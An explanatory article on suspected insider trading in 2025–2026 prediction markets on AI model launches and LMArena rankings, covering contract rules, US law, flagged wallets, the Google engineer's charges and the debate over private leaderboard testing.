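# Insider-trading concerns in the 2025 Polymarket and Kalshi markets on AI releases

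## How bets on AI launches work, and the rules on inside information

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, websites where people trade contracts on whether a future event will happen. In 2025 both offered contracts on artificial intelligence as well as on politics and popular culture. People could bet on the day a company would release a new model, or on which company's model would lead LMArena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. Some traders placed winning bets so shortly before an announcement that reporters and other traders suspected the bets came from employees of the AI companies. In 2026 OpenAI fired an employee over such trading, and US prosecutors charged a Google engineer over bets on Google's search rankings.

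Betting on AI was small by the standards of finance, but it grew quickly. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) put trading across all AI prediction markets at around $20 million for August 2025. Kalshi's share of that trading had grown tenfold since the start of the year, according to *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (PYMNTS, 2025).

### What a contract pays

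An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract on whether a model will launch this month costs 40 cents, and a trader buys 1,000 contracts for $400. If the model launches in time, the trader collects $1,000, a profit of $600. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $400.

A buyer who pays 40 cents for a $1 contract breaks even, fees aside, if such events happen 40% of the time, so traders read the price as an implied probability of about 40%. A trader who puts the chance at 60% after careful research expects to make 20 cents a contract, while one who has seen the launch schedule expects to make nearly 60 cents.

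A trader who buys 1,000 contracts for $400 can profit before the launch. If a rumour lifts the price to 75 cents, the trader can sell them for $750 and keep the $350 profit whatever happens afterwards. Someone with early knowledge therefore only has to buy before the news spreads, and can sell before the market's resolution, when the platform decides which side to pay. Early knowledge of a delay can also be profitable. An employee who learns that a launch has slipped past the end of the month can buy "No" contracts at about 60 cents each and collect $1 for each when the month ends.

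### The rules of a launch market

The outcome of a bet on an AI launch depends on what the contract counts as a launch. Struct, a website that reproduces Polymarket's contracts and trades, gives the full rules for the contracts on Gemini 3.0, the Google model that traders were waiting for in the autumn of 2025. Google had to make the model available to the general public. An open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join counted, but a closed beta or other private access did not. Google also had to announce the release, so an unannounced model that users found in a Google product would not have counted. The model could be called "Gemini 3.0 Pro" or have a different name if people recognised it as the successor to Gemini 2.0, but models in the 2.5 line did not qualify.

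Each of these single-date contracts paid only if the launch fell on one particular day in US Eastern time, so a release at 10 p.m. on a Tuesday in California would have counted as Wednesday's. A deadline contract pays if the launch happens on or before a given date. Its price should be about the sum of the prices of the single-date contracts for the remaining days up to that date. If nothing has launched yet, and the contracts for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday cost 10, 20 and 5 cents, then a "by Thursday" contract should cost about 35 cents.

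The difference matters to anyone with inside information, meaning confidential facts relevant to the outcome that a trader learns through a job or other position of trust. In the example, an employee who knows that the launch is set for Wednesday could turn $100 into $500 by betting on that date, or into about $286 by betting on the deadline. But if engineers find a fault and the launch moves to Thursday, the single-date bet loses everything and the deadline bet still pays. Single-date contracts therefore favor traders with exact information from shortly before the launch, while rough knowledge of the company's plans is enough for a deadline market.

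The rules for the Gemini markets named official information from Google as the main source for settling bets, with a consensus of credible reporting as a check. The company whose staff knew the release date was therefore also the main source on whether it had been met. The markets were also small. One single-date contract drew $497,000 in trading from 448 traders, and Struct shows $370,000 from 468 traders for another.

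The work involved in a launch gives some idea of who knows the date, though AI companies do not publish lists of those people. Executives choose the date. Engineers put the model on servers with enough capacity for the public, and other staff write the documentation, set the prices and prepare the announcement. Outside testers with early access know at least that the model exists and roughly how finished it is, and journalists may receive a briefing under embargo. Executives and product managers might have a target weeks ahead, though targets slip. The wider circle probably learns a firm date only in the last days, when that information is also most useful for a bet on a single date.

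### Kalshi and Polymarket in 2025

The same bet left very different traces on the two platforms. Kalshi was a designated contract market, an exchange that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, licenses and supervises. Its customers must prove their identity before trading, and it reports all trades to the CFTC daily (Hong, 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). An investigator at Kalshi can therefore start with the name of the customer who placed the bet.

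Polymarket left the United States in 2022 after trouble with the CFTC and later bought a licensed American firm so it could return, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2025 it was still open only to people outside the country, and in March 2026 most of its trading still took place on the offshore exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). Customers there trade through wallets, cryptocurrency addresses that carry no owner's name. Every trade is recorded on a public blockchain with the wallet, the time, and the price, so outsiders could watch suspicious bets almost as they happened without knowing who made them.

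Kalshi already banned insider trading in 2025 and enforced the ban. It opened more than 200 investigations that year, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), and its staff checked suspicious bettors against social media and employment records. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* describes one case, announced by Kalshi in February 2026, in which the exchange suspended a video editor for two years and fined the editor $20,397.58, including $5,397.58 in profit.

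Polymarket was less strict than Kalshi in 2025. Jindra and Golemac wrote in *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info?* (February 2026) that Kalshi banned trading on nonpublic information more explicitly, and that Polymarket's weaker identity checks made such trading easier. Both companies announced changes on 23 March 2026. Kalshi began using technical measures to block politicians, athletes and some others in advance from certain politics and sports markets. That description doesn't mention the staff of AI companies, who had to rely on the general ban to know whether they could trade.

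Polymarket rewrote the rules for both of its exchanges and presented the changes as a clarification of existing requirements. Traders now may not use confidential information if doing so would violate a duty of trust or confidence owed to someone else. They also may not trade on a tip if they know, or have reason to know, that the tipper could not lawfully have made the trade. People with enough authority to affect an outcome may not bet on it, so an executive who can change a launch date is barred from betting on that date even without confidential information.

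### Which US laws apply

A platform can ban or fine a customer under its own rules, but criminal penalties depend on the law, and the best-known law on insider trading, securities law, probably does not cover bets on AI launches. US courts recognise two theories of insider trading. Under the classical theory, company insiders cheat the shareholders, to whom they owe a duty, when they trade the company's shares on secret information. Under the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a person commits fraud by using confidential information for gain in breach of a duty to its source. Mitts and Ofir point out in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that both theories in securities law require a security, and that contracts on geopolitical or economic events are unlikely to be securities. A contract on Gemini's launch date seems unlikely to be one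 either, since it gives its holder no stake in Google. An engineer who bought Google shares before a launch would therefore face securities law, but probably not if the purchase was an event contract.

That leaves the law of commodities and derivatives, where the classical theory of insider trading is hard to apply. An event contract has no shareholders, as Samuel, Leonard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulation of Trading in Prediction Markets*, so cases rest on misappropriation. The wronged party is the source of the information, usually an employer, not the person who took the other side of the bet. It seems to follow that if a company knowingly let its staff bet on its own launch date, it would be hard to accuse them of misappropriation, though Polymarket's current ban on people who can influence an outcome might still cover some of them.

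The main provision is Rule 180.1, which the CFTC adopted in 2011 and modelled on the securities rule against fraud. It prohibits intentional or reckless fraud in connection with swaps, futures and sales of commodities, but not all trading on nonpublic information. In *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011), the release that introduced the rule, the Commission noted that derivatives markets had long let people trade on nonpublic information they had obtained lawfully. For example, a grain company that sells futures because of what it knows about its own stores is using the market as intended. The Commission prohibited trading on nonpublic information "in breach of a pre-existing duty", or when the trader got the information through fraud or deception. The exchange operator CME Group had unsuccessfully asked it to leave misappropriation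 out of the rule.

Such a duty can come from a law, an agreement or another understanding, so an ordinary confidentiality clause in an employment contract may be enough. The Commission does not have to prove that the trade moved the price or caused anyone in the market to lose money. In an advisory of 25 February 2026, reprinted by Mondo Visione, it confirmed that it could apply the rule against misappropriation to designated contract markets, including prediction markets. Polymarket's offshore exchange is not a designated contract market, and Mitts and Ofir argue that its unsettled status gave informed traders a reason to prefer it to Kalshi.

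The first direct charges came in April 2026 and concerned Polymarket. Federal prosecutors and the CFTC accused Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, of using classified plans to bet on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argue that the bets were gambling and that a swap must have a direct connection to an economic outcome (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). The judge asked the lawyers to consider Venezuela's oil. Prosecutors say that the contracts are inherently economic (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*).

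Other courts have not settled whether these contracts are swaps either. *A Swap By Any Other Name, Part II* (Jacobs, 2026) describes appeal judges who seemed to doubt that Kalshi's sports contracts are swaps. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the question was still undecided in Van Dyke's case when the trial was about to open on 7 December. A contract on an AI launch should meet any economic test more easily than one on a football match, because a major model affects the revenue of its maker and its rivals, but no ruling has settled this.

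Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, which applies whether or not the contract is a swap. The offence is a scheme to take money or property by deception using electronic communications. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court treated an employer's confidential business information as property. But a 2025 appeals decision, *United States v. Chastain*, requires, as Mitts and Ofir read it, that the information had commercial value to the party it was taken from. They doubt that military plans always meet this test. A launch date is more likely to meet it, because companies that keep launch dates secret usually do so to keep competitors guessing. A defendant could still reply that the company sold nothing and lost nothing when an employee placed a bet.

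### An employee, a friend and an outsider

The clearest case is an employee who knows a launch date and bets on it. The employee owes the company a duty to keep the date confidential and has used it for private gain. This is misappropriation under Rule 180.1 if the contract is a swap or otherwise covered by the rule, and it is probably wire fraud. It also breaks both platforms' current rules.

A friend who learns a release date from an employee is harder to prosecute than the employee, because the friend owes the company no direct duty. Under *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a securities case, prosecutors must show that the tipper breached a duty for a personal benefit, which Coffee says in *Event Contracts and Prediction Markets* can be difficult. Under the same ruling, a gift of information to a friend or relative who trades on it can count as a benefit. It is uncertain how much of this applies to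 event contracts, because the CFTC has said that securities precedents will guide but not bind it. Coffee also points to section 1348 of the federal criminal code, a 2002 statute that covers commodities and seems to remove most or all of the *Dirks* test. Polymarket's simpler rule bars the friend from trading if the friend had reason to know that the employee could not.

The outsider has noticed the name of an unreleased model in code that the company left public. This person owes no duty to anyone and deceived no one, so the bet is lawful, and both the CFTC's 2011 release and Polymarket's rules allow it. Samuel and colleagues put such research in the same category as that of "Theo", a trader who made more than $80 million by studying polls before the 2024 US election. The bet would not be lawful if the outsider had broken into a private repository or seen the name as a tester under a confidentiality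 agreement.

The three bets could look identical on Polymarket's public record, which does not show how the trader knew about the launch. Each could appear as a large purchase by a new wallet the day before the launch.

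## Suspicious bets before OpenAI and Google launches

### OpenAI's browser, October 2025

OpenAI launched its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 wallets with no previous trades on Polymarket bet a combined $309,486 that it would happen. These figures come from the financial data company Unusual Whales, whose analysis appeared in a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

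Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI was preparing a browser, and Kalshi's contract on a launch in 2025 stayed above 80 cents for most of October, according to Kalshi's *OpenAI finally unveils AI powered Atlas web browser* (2025). Polymarket's traders were less sure, pricing the equivalent contract at 71 cents about a day before it settled, according to Polyguana's *OpenAI browser in 2025*, an archive of Polymarket prices. The public had no firm date until the morning of the launch, when OpenAI posted a teaser on X and the Kalshi price went to 99 cents.

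Much more money went into a Polymarket market on whether the browser would be out by 31 October, which drew $5.5 million in trading, according to Accrue's *OpenAI browser by October 31*. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* reports that a trader using a new wallet bet $40,000 on a launch by the end of the month and made $7,000. Winning contracts pay $1 each, so the trader must have bought 47,000 of them at about 85 cents each. That price implied that the chance of a launch in October was already around 85%.

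That makes the bet look less remarkable, but the 85-cent price needs explaining. A launch by 31 October is also a launch in 2025, so the October contract should never have cost more than the one for the whole year, which stood at 71 cents a day before settlement. The wallet may have bought at another time, when both prices were higher. Or its own order and those of other new wallets may have pushed the price up, in which case some of the 85 cents already reflected whatever those buyers knew. A stake of $309,486 earns about $55,000 at 85 cents and about $126,000 at 71 cents.

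There may also have been fewer than 13 people with inside information behind the 13 wallets, since one person can open several. Insider Finder, a monitoring tool made by the analytics company Polysights, posted the $40,000 bet on X as the work of a possible insider, and some of its followers copied the trade. A bet by a single employee, or by a confident outsider, could have drawn several imitators with new wallets. The timing still fits a late leak from inside the company. It is reasonable to suspect that somebody knew, but the trades are not enough to identify anyone.

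### How Unusual Whales chose its suspects

The browser bets were among 77 positions in 60 wallets that Unusual Whales flagged as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Those events included the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Its criteria included the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. One of the wallets appeared in November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Its owner bet that Altman would return, made more than $16,000 and never used the wallet to trade again.

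An insider might well behave like that, but so might other people. Someone who follows OpenAI closely but doesn't care about elections or football could open an account for one bet and then leave. An experienced trader might use a new wallet so that others can't copy the trade. Altman's dismissal was also major news, and an outsider could have guessed it would not last.

If insiders are rare, even a good filter can flag mostly innocent traders. Suppose 1,000 wallets bet on a launch and 10 of them belong to insiders. A filter that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag about 58 wallets, about 50 of which belong to innocent traders. This example is hypothetical, and the real share of insiders could be higher or lower. Nobody has published a list of confirmed insiders to check the 60 wallets against, so the error rate of the filter that flagged them is unknown.

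Counting only winners also makes it hard to judge how unusual the betting was. Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, sees the clustering of new wallets as the giveaway, but the $309,486 includes only what they bet "on the right outcome". A fuller comparison would also count the new wallets that bet against the browser in the same 40 hours and those that appeared before launches that didn't happen. The record of Polysights has a similar weakness. Roughly 85% of the trades it flagged on X won, but a trader who buys only 85-cent contracts should win about that often without any inside information.

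Repeated success at long odds would be better evidence. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes a second detection system that found accounts "oddly good at predicting OpenAI launch dates", at least one of which traded only on OpenAI. An account that makes five unrelated bets at 30 cents each has about a 1 in 400 chance of winning them all by luck. Even so, a search through thousands of accounts will turn up a few that were lucky, and a specialist who reads OpenAI's public code every day could have a lawful advantage.

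### Gemini 3 and Gemini 3 Flash

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon reportedly made more than $150,000 by picking the day. Accounts differ on whether the bet concerned Gemini 3.0 or Gemini 3.0 Flash, a faster model in the same family, but the market records suggest it was Gemini 3.0. Accrue's *What day will Gemini 3.0 be released* reproduces 18 contracts, one for each day from 13 to 29 November and one for any later date. Gizmodo describes AlphaRaccoon's win as a bet on the exact launch day and dates it to November. Flash came out on 17 December, so a bet on its launch day could not have paid out in November.

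The contract for 18 November accounted for $9.3 million of the $13.5 million traded across the set, while none of the other 17 reached $500,000. The last recorded daily change for the 18 November contract was a rise of 35.4 cents to $1, which suggests a price of about 65 cents the day before. The contracts for 19 and 20 November fell by about 16 and 8 cents, apparently over the same day. Most traders therefore seem to have already expected the right date and seen the next two days as the most likely alternatives.

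How suspicious AlphaRaccoon's bet looks depends on when the account bought. At 65 cents, a trader would have to stake almost $280,000 to make $150,000, and would be betting on the favourite. At 20 cents, the stake would be under $40,000, and the trader would be betting on a date that the market price gave only a 20% chance. Gizmodo calls the bet much less lopsided than the account's later bets on Google's search rankings. The bet alone is weak evidence of insider trading. It looks more suspicious now that prosecutors say a Google engineer ran the account, but the engineer could also have been acting on public rumours.

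Ten days after the Gemini 3 launch, a separate group of accounts attracted attention for bets on Gemini 3.0 Flash. ChainCatcher's *Suspected Google insider leaks the release deadline for Gemini 3.0 Flash* (2025) reported findings from PolyBeats, which monitors Polymarket. One account, gladitya, had put $14,000 into "No" for 30 November, "No" for 15 December and "Yes" for 31 December, which would all pay if Flash came out between 16 and 31 December. Its only earlier trade was a winning bet on another Gemini release, which made nearly $10,000. A second account, NCW, had put $17,810 on the same window and had no other history. A third, ambuscade, held more than $50,000 in the market, although its last five positions had averaged under $50.

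The bets that Gemini 3.0 Flash would be released between 16 and 31 December were correct. Struct's *Gemini 3.0 Flash released by December 17* shows that contract trading at 99.9 cents for "Yes" at the end, and the release came on the second day of the window. But the market also expected a release in that window. On 28 November, traders gave Flash a 9% chance of arriving by 15 December and a 91% chance by 31 December, which implies an 82% chance of a release between those dates. Anyone who agreed with the majority could have placed the same bets.

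The accounts may have bought before most traders came to the same view. Gladitya's holdings were already up more than 40%, so the account had probably paid about 65 to 70 cents for contracts then worth over 90. That shows some foresight, though a 16-day range is much less precise than the date an employee might know. Three traders with matching positions are also easy to find in a market of this size. The contract for 15 December alone attracted 1,171 traders, according to Struct's *Gemini 3.0 Flash released by December 15*. The sudden jump in ambuscade's stakes, from tens of dollars to tens of thousands, is harder to explain as ordinary behaviour than the choice of dates.

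### GPT-5.2, December 2025

In the week before 11 December, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made just over $13,000 in total, The Information reported.

Of the launch bets that drew suspicion that autumn, the four accounts' bets on GPT-5.2 are the easiest to explain without an insider. In the first week of December, technology reporters wrote that OpenAI was rushing the model out in response to Gemini 3 and could release it as early as the 9th. A reader who believed them had good reason to buy a contract with a deadline of the 13th. According to Polyguana's archive, traders put $9.2 million through another Polymarket contract, on whether OpenAI would release a new model on exactly 11 December. An employee who was sure of that date could have made more there, but a cautious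 one might have kept to the later deadline, so the accounts' choice of contract doesn't rule out inside knowledge.

### The dismissal at OpenAI

By OpenAI's own account, at least one of its employees traded on inside information. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff in a message in early 2026 that the company had dismissed someone who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". Wired reported the dismissal in February and described it as the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing an employee over such trades.

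OpenAI did not name the person or describe the trades, so the dismissal doesn't confirm that an insider owned the browser wallets, the GPT-5.2 accounts, or any of the 60 wallets on Unusual Whales' list. It does make the general suspicion more credible. OpenAI concluded that one of its employees had taken this sort of risk, which weakens the argument that well-paid AI staff would not endanger their jobs for a few thousand dollars on Polymarket.

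### AlphaRaccoon and Google's Year in Search

The fullest evidence concerns a market on Google's Year in Search rather than on AI models. Google publishes this list of the year's top trending searches every December, and in 2025 Polymarket offered contracts on who would rank first among people. The account AlphaRaccoon made more than $1 million when the results came out on 4 December. Haeju Jeong, a blockchain engineer who trades on Polymarket, counted 22 correct bets out of 23 and said on X that the account belonged to a Google insider.

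On 27 May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The CFTC sued him the same day. Spagnuolo, an Italian citizen who lived in Switzerland, had worked for Google since 2014. According to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he opened the AlphaRaccoon account in May 2024 and used it to trade shortly after looking at confidential data in an internal Google tool. No court has ruled on these allegations.

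The allegations against Spagnuolo are much more specific than anything known about the launch bets. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* (2026) summarizes the two complaints, which allege that he opened the Year in Search data on about 15 October and began betting the next day. He first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would come top. On 27 November he allegedly looked again and learned that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar. About three hours later he bet on d4vd, whose market price implied almost no chance of winning. Gizmodo reports that the bet returned nearly 20 times the stake, which implies an average price of around 5 cents.

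The change of mind is more telling than the score of 22 out of 23. Those bets were not 23 separate predictions, because only one person can come first. Anyone who knew that it would be d4vd also knew that "No" would win on every rival. Most of the money went on exactly such bets. Lee (2026), in *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info*, quotes four of them from the criminal complaint:

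| Bet | Stake | Average implied probability | Profit at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori not first | $937,688 | 85% | about $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV not first | $613,587 | 56% | about $482,000 |
| Donald Trump not first | $509,149 | 90% | about $57,000 |
| Donald Trump not in the top five | $171,612 | 66% | about $88,000 |

The last column is calculated from the stakes and prices. The percentages must be the price of "No", because if they were the price of "Yes", the Censori bet alone would have made over $5 million, several times the account's whole profit. These four bets took up about 81% of the money, and each was on an outcome priced as more likely than not. The complaint describes the bets as being on outcomes priced as unlikely, which is true of the d4vd bet but not of these four. Much of the alleged scheme therefore consisted of betting heavily on probable outcomes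 while knowing they were certain. An insider could have had the same reason to place the $40,000 browser bet at 85 cents, so the high entry price doesn't rule out insider trading.

The case against Spagnuolo does not cover the bets on Gemini, and nobody has charged him over the $150,000 from Gemini 3. The complaint, as Lee quotes it, assigns the entire $2,754,092 at risk to about 25 Year in Search outcomes, and the alleged profit of about $1.2 million comes from the same bets. The Justice Department's statement is less clear, because it refers only to markets related to Google's internal information and to trades between 15 October and 4 December, a period that includes the Gemini 3 launch.

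Prosecutors also say he tried to hide the proceeds. After the markets paid out, about 5.045 million USDC.e, a digital token meant to be worth a dollar, left the AlphaRaccoon account for another wallet. Some of the money passed through a service that advertises privacy, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). The username disappeared from the account after traders had begun calling its owner a Google insider. The CFTC says in its complaint that these traders' suspicions informed the investigation. The traders had also been trying to profit, and Allyn (2026), in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, quotes Discord users who told others to look at AlphaRaccoon's positions before betting.

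Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case on 2 September 2026. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which quotes Wired's report of the motion, notes that he does not outright deny making money from Google's internal information. His lawyers argue instead that the bets were not swaps, and that if they were, a charity raffle would be a swap too. They also say that US law doesn't apply to a foreigner who bets from Zurich on an offshore exchange, and that the data had no commercial value to Google. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

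The defence's argument about location may be the most difficult for prosecutors. They point out that Polymarket has its headquarters in New York, that most of the team that created the contracts worked there, and that computers in the United States help to validate trades on the blockchain. Akin's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* notes that the court in an earlier case, *Phillips*, did not accept the location of computers as enough, and suggests that the government's best answer may be the harm to Google, an American company. That answer depends on the data having had value, and the complaint says it did because a coordinated release brings Google users, press coverage and advertising. If the defence wins on location, AI company staff who live abroad and bet offshore may face less risk of US prosecution.

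### What AI companies tell their staff

OpenAI forbids employees to use confidential company information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets", its spokesperson Kayla Wood told Wired. Google said that betting with confidential information is a serious breach of its policies, and it put Spagnuolo on leave. Prosecutors say he had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality and ethics rules. The Information reported that other technology companies were extending their share-trading rules to prediction markets by December 2025.

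Both companies' statements concern the use of confidential information, and neither completely bars employees from betting on their employer. This makes some cases hard to judge, such as an OpenAI engineer who doesn't know the launch date but can tell from the mood in the office that it is close. A complete ban on bets about the company would be easier to apply, since nobody would have to prove what the engineer knew.

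The main difficulty with bets on launches is likely to be proving that the bettor had inside information. Debevoise observes that the complaint against Spagnuolo relies heavily on the order in which he opened the data and placed the bets, and advises companies to log and review access to such material. Google says that the tool he used was open to all its employees, so there were a great many possible suspects, but each visit to the data could leave a record. An employee who learns a launch date from a meeting, a calendar or a colleague may leave no record.

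## Bets on which company tops the LMArena leaderboard

A company decides when to launch its own model, but first place on LMArena also depends on other companies' models and the votes of thousands of users. Inside information from one company therefore improves a bettor's chances of picking the leader but rarely guarantees a win.

### How votes become scores

An LMArena user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or for a tie. LMArena ranks the models using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings. It estimates strength from which opponents a model beat as well as how often it won, because a simple count of wins would overrate a model that had mostly faced weak opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Arena score is a rescaled version of that estimate.

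The gap between two models' scores corresponds to a predicted share of votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability that a model with score x beats one with score y as 1/(1 + 10^((y − x)/400)). By this formula, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

A contract on first place pays in full however small the lead, and the lead can be small. On 24 November 2026, the top three models, all Google's, scored 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). By a rough calculation, a score based on 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the order of models this close is partly luck until many more people have voted.

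LMArena also has a setting called style control, which adjusts scores for the length and formatting of answers. A model that wins partly because it writes long answers with many headings and lists will score lower with the setting on. This can change which model ranks first, so a bettor has to know whether a contract uses style control.

### What the contracts pay on

Polymarket Explorer's *will google have the top ai model on august 31*, a Struct page, gives the rules of a typical 2025 market. The table compares them with the rules DeFi Rate describes for December 2026. The Kalshi column also matches Kalshi's undated contract terms, *TOPMODEL*, except that those terms don't mention style control.

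| | Polymarket, August 2025 | Polymarket, December 2026 | Kalshi, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on | A company | A company | One named model |
| Time of check (US Eastern) | Noon | Noon | 10 a.m. |
| Style control | Off | Off | Off |
| First place goes to | Highest Arena score | Highest rank | Highest "Rank (UB)" |
| Tie-breaks | Alphabetical order of companies | Arena score with hidden decimals, then alphabetical order | Arena score, then most votes, then earlier release |

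Under the 2025 rules, a tie between Google and xAI would have gone to Google because its name comes first alphabetically. The hidden decimals now make that outcome much less likely. Polymarket has also run markets with style control on, including Polymarket Explorer's *will openai have the top ai model at the end of december*, whose rules describe style control on as LMArena's default setting. So in December 2025, someone who opened the leaderboard without changing its settings would have seen the wrong table for a contract with style control off.

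Kalshi's Rank (UB) accounts for the margin of error. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are ahead of it by more than that margin, so ties are common and several models can share first place. In Robinhood's year-end contract, *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a tie on Rank (UB) meant that every option resolved to "No", so a trader could pick the model with the highest score and still lose.

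Betting on a named model is also riskier than betting on a company. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but all three models listed on Kalshi lost. A Google employee who knew that a new model was about to take the lead could have bought "Google" on Polymarket. On Kalshi, if the new model wasn't listed, the employee could only have bet against the listed models.

By 2026 Polymarket also offered contracts on a new model's debut score on the leaderboard. Polymarket Explorer lists four for a Claude Mythos model, with thresholds from 1,520 to 1,550 and about $500,000 in total trading. These seem to suit an insider better than a contract on first place, because a lab that has already tested its model on LMArena has a good estimate of that score and doesn't need to know anything about its rivals.

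### Who can know a ranking early

Staff at an AI lab can know roughly where an unreleased model will rank. Under a 2024 policy quoted by Willison (2024), LMArena lets companies test unreleased models anonymously, and users vote on them without learning what they are. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the company announced such models on the leaderboard after they had collected 2,000 votes. Before then, a lab could compare its private score with its rivals' public scores.

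An employee who knows how well their company's unreleased model performs can still misjudge which company will lead, because a rival may have an unreleased model too. Singh and colleagues describe a week in November 2024 when a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a new version of ChatGPT-4o took it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took it back on the 21st. An OpenAI employee who bet on the 20th that the company would finish the month in first place could have been right about how well OpenAI's model would perform and still lost. LMArena's staff are better placed to predict the leader because they can see the votes on every company's test models.

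Kalshi's rules for 2026 appear to bar employees of the ranking source and anyone who holds "material, non-public information", according to a listing reproduced in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* This ban is broader than Rule 180.1, which requires a breach of duty or some other deception.

Outsiders can sometimes recognise a code-named model from the way it answers. For example, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 LMArena battles between January and March 2025 and identified the companies behind many of the anonymous models in them. A user who does this on a smaller scale learns that a model exists and gets some idea of its quality, but sees too few votes to know its score. Betting on that knowledge would normally be lawful.

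### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March. Several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

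Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's strength, because the highest-scoring version probably owes part of its score to luck. To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper also simulated the effect, but it gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

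LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and was unrelated to its real data. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users voted. It said the scores of the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B differed by no more than the expected noise. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any company could test as many versions as the site had capacity for and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. However, it promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel.

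LMArena's estimate of the gain from luck is plausible. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 equally good versions would on average be a little over two standard errors too high, or about 14 points. A gain of 100 points would require real differences between the versions, and those differences would not fade with more votes. LMArena considers that kind of gain a benefit because it helps companies find their best model.

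Private testing, which the two sides debated as a matter of fairness between companies, also matters to bettors. Meta's staff could compare 27 versions before the public had a score for any of them. Willison points out that the version of Llama 4 that did well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. A bettor who tried the released model to guess its rank would have been testing the wrong version.

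### Foster McCoy's bet on Gemini

In early August 2025 Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against OpenAI's new model, GPT-5. Raab reports that McCoy noticed people misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour GPT-5. He put $4,500 on Google's Gemini to be "Best AI This Month" and sold when other bettors came to agree with him. If the $10,000 was all profit, the price more than tripled while he held the contracts, so he must have paid about 31 cents or less for each, since a contract can't be worth more than $1.

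The other bettors had probably misread the style control setting, though Raab doesn't specify. CSET's *Worth Knowing* reported that the strongest version of GPT-5 took first place on LMArena. Polymarket's August contract used the table with style control off, and some people at the time understood that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still ahead there. In a forum thread titled *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*, a commenter corrected a blogger who had taken Google's high odds as a sign that Gemini 3 would arrive in August. The blogger at first replied that GPT-5 must be ahead even without style control, but later changed the article.

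Gemini 2.5 Pro won Kalshi's contract for August, according to DeFi Rate, so McCoy's reading was right. He seems to have needed only the contract's rules and a public web page. On a list of trades, though, his bet might have looked suspicious, because it was a large and very profitable purchase against the crowd just after a major launch. But it was one of many trades he had made on Kalshi since January, which totaled $3.2 million and earned him $170,000. That return of about 5% looks more like the result of steady trading than of a few certain wins.

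### No specific case of a suspicious bet

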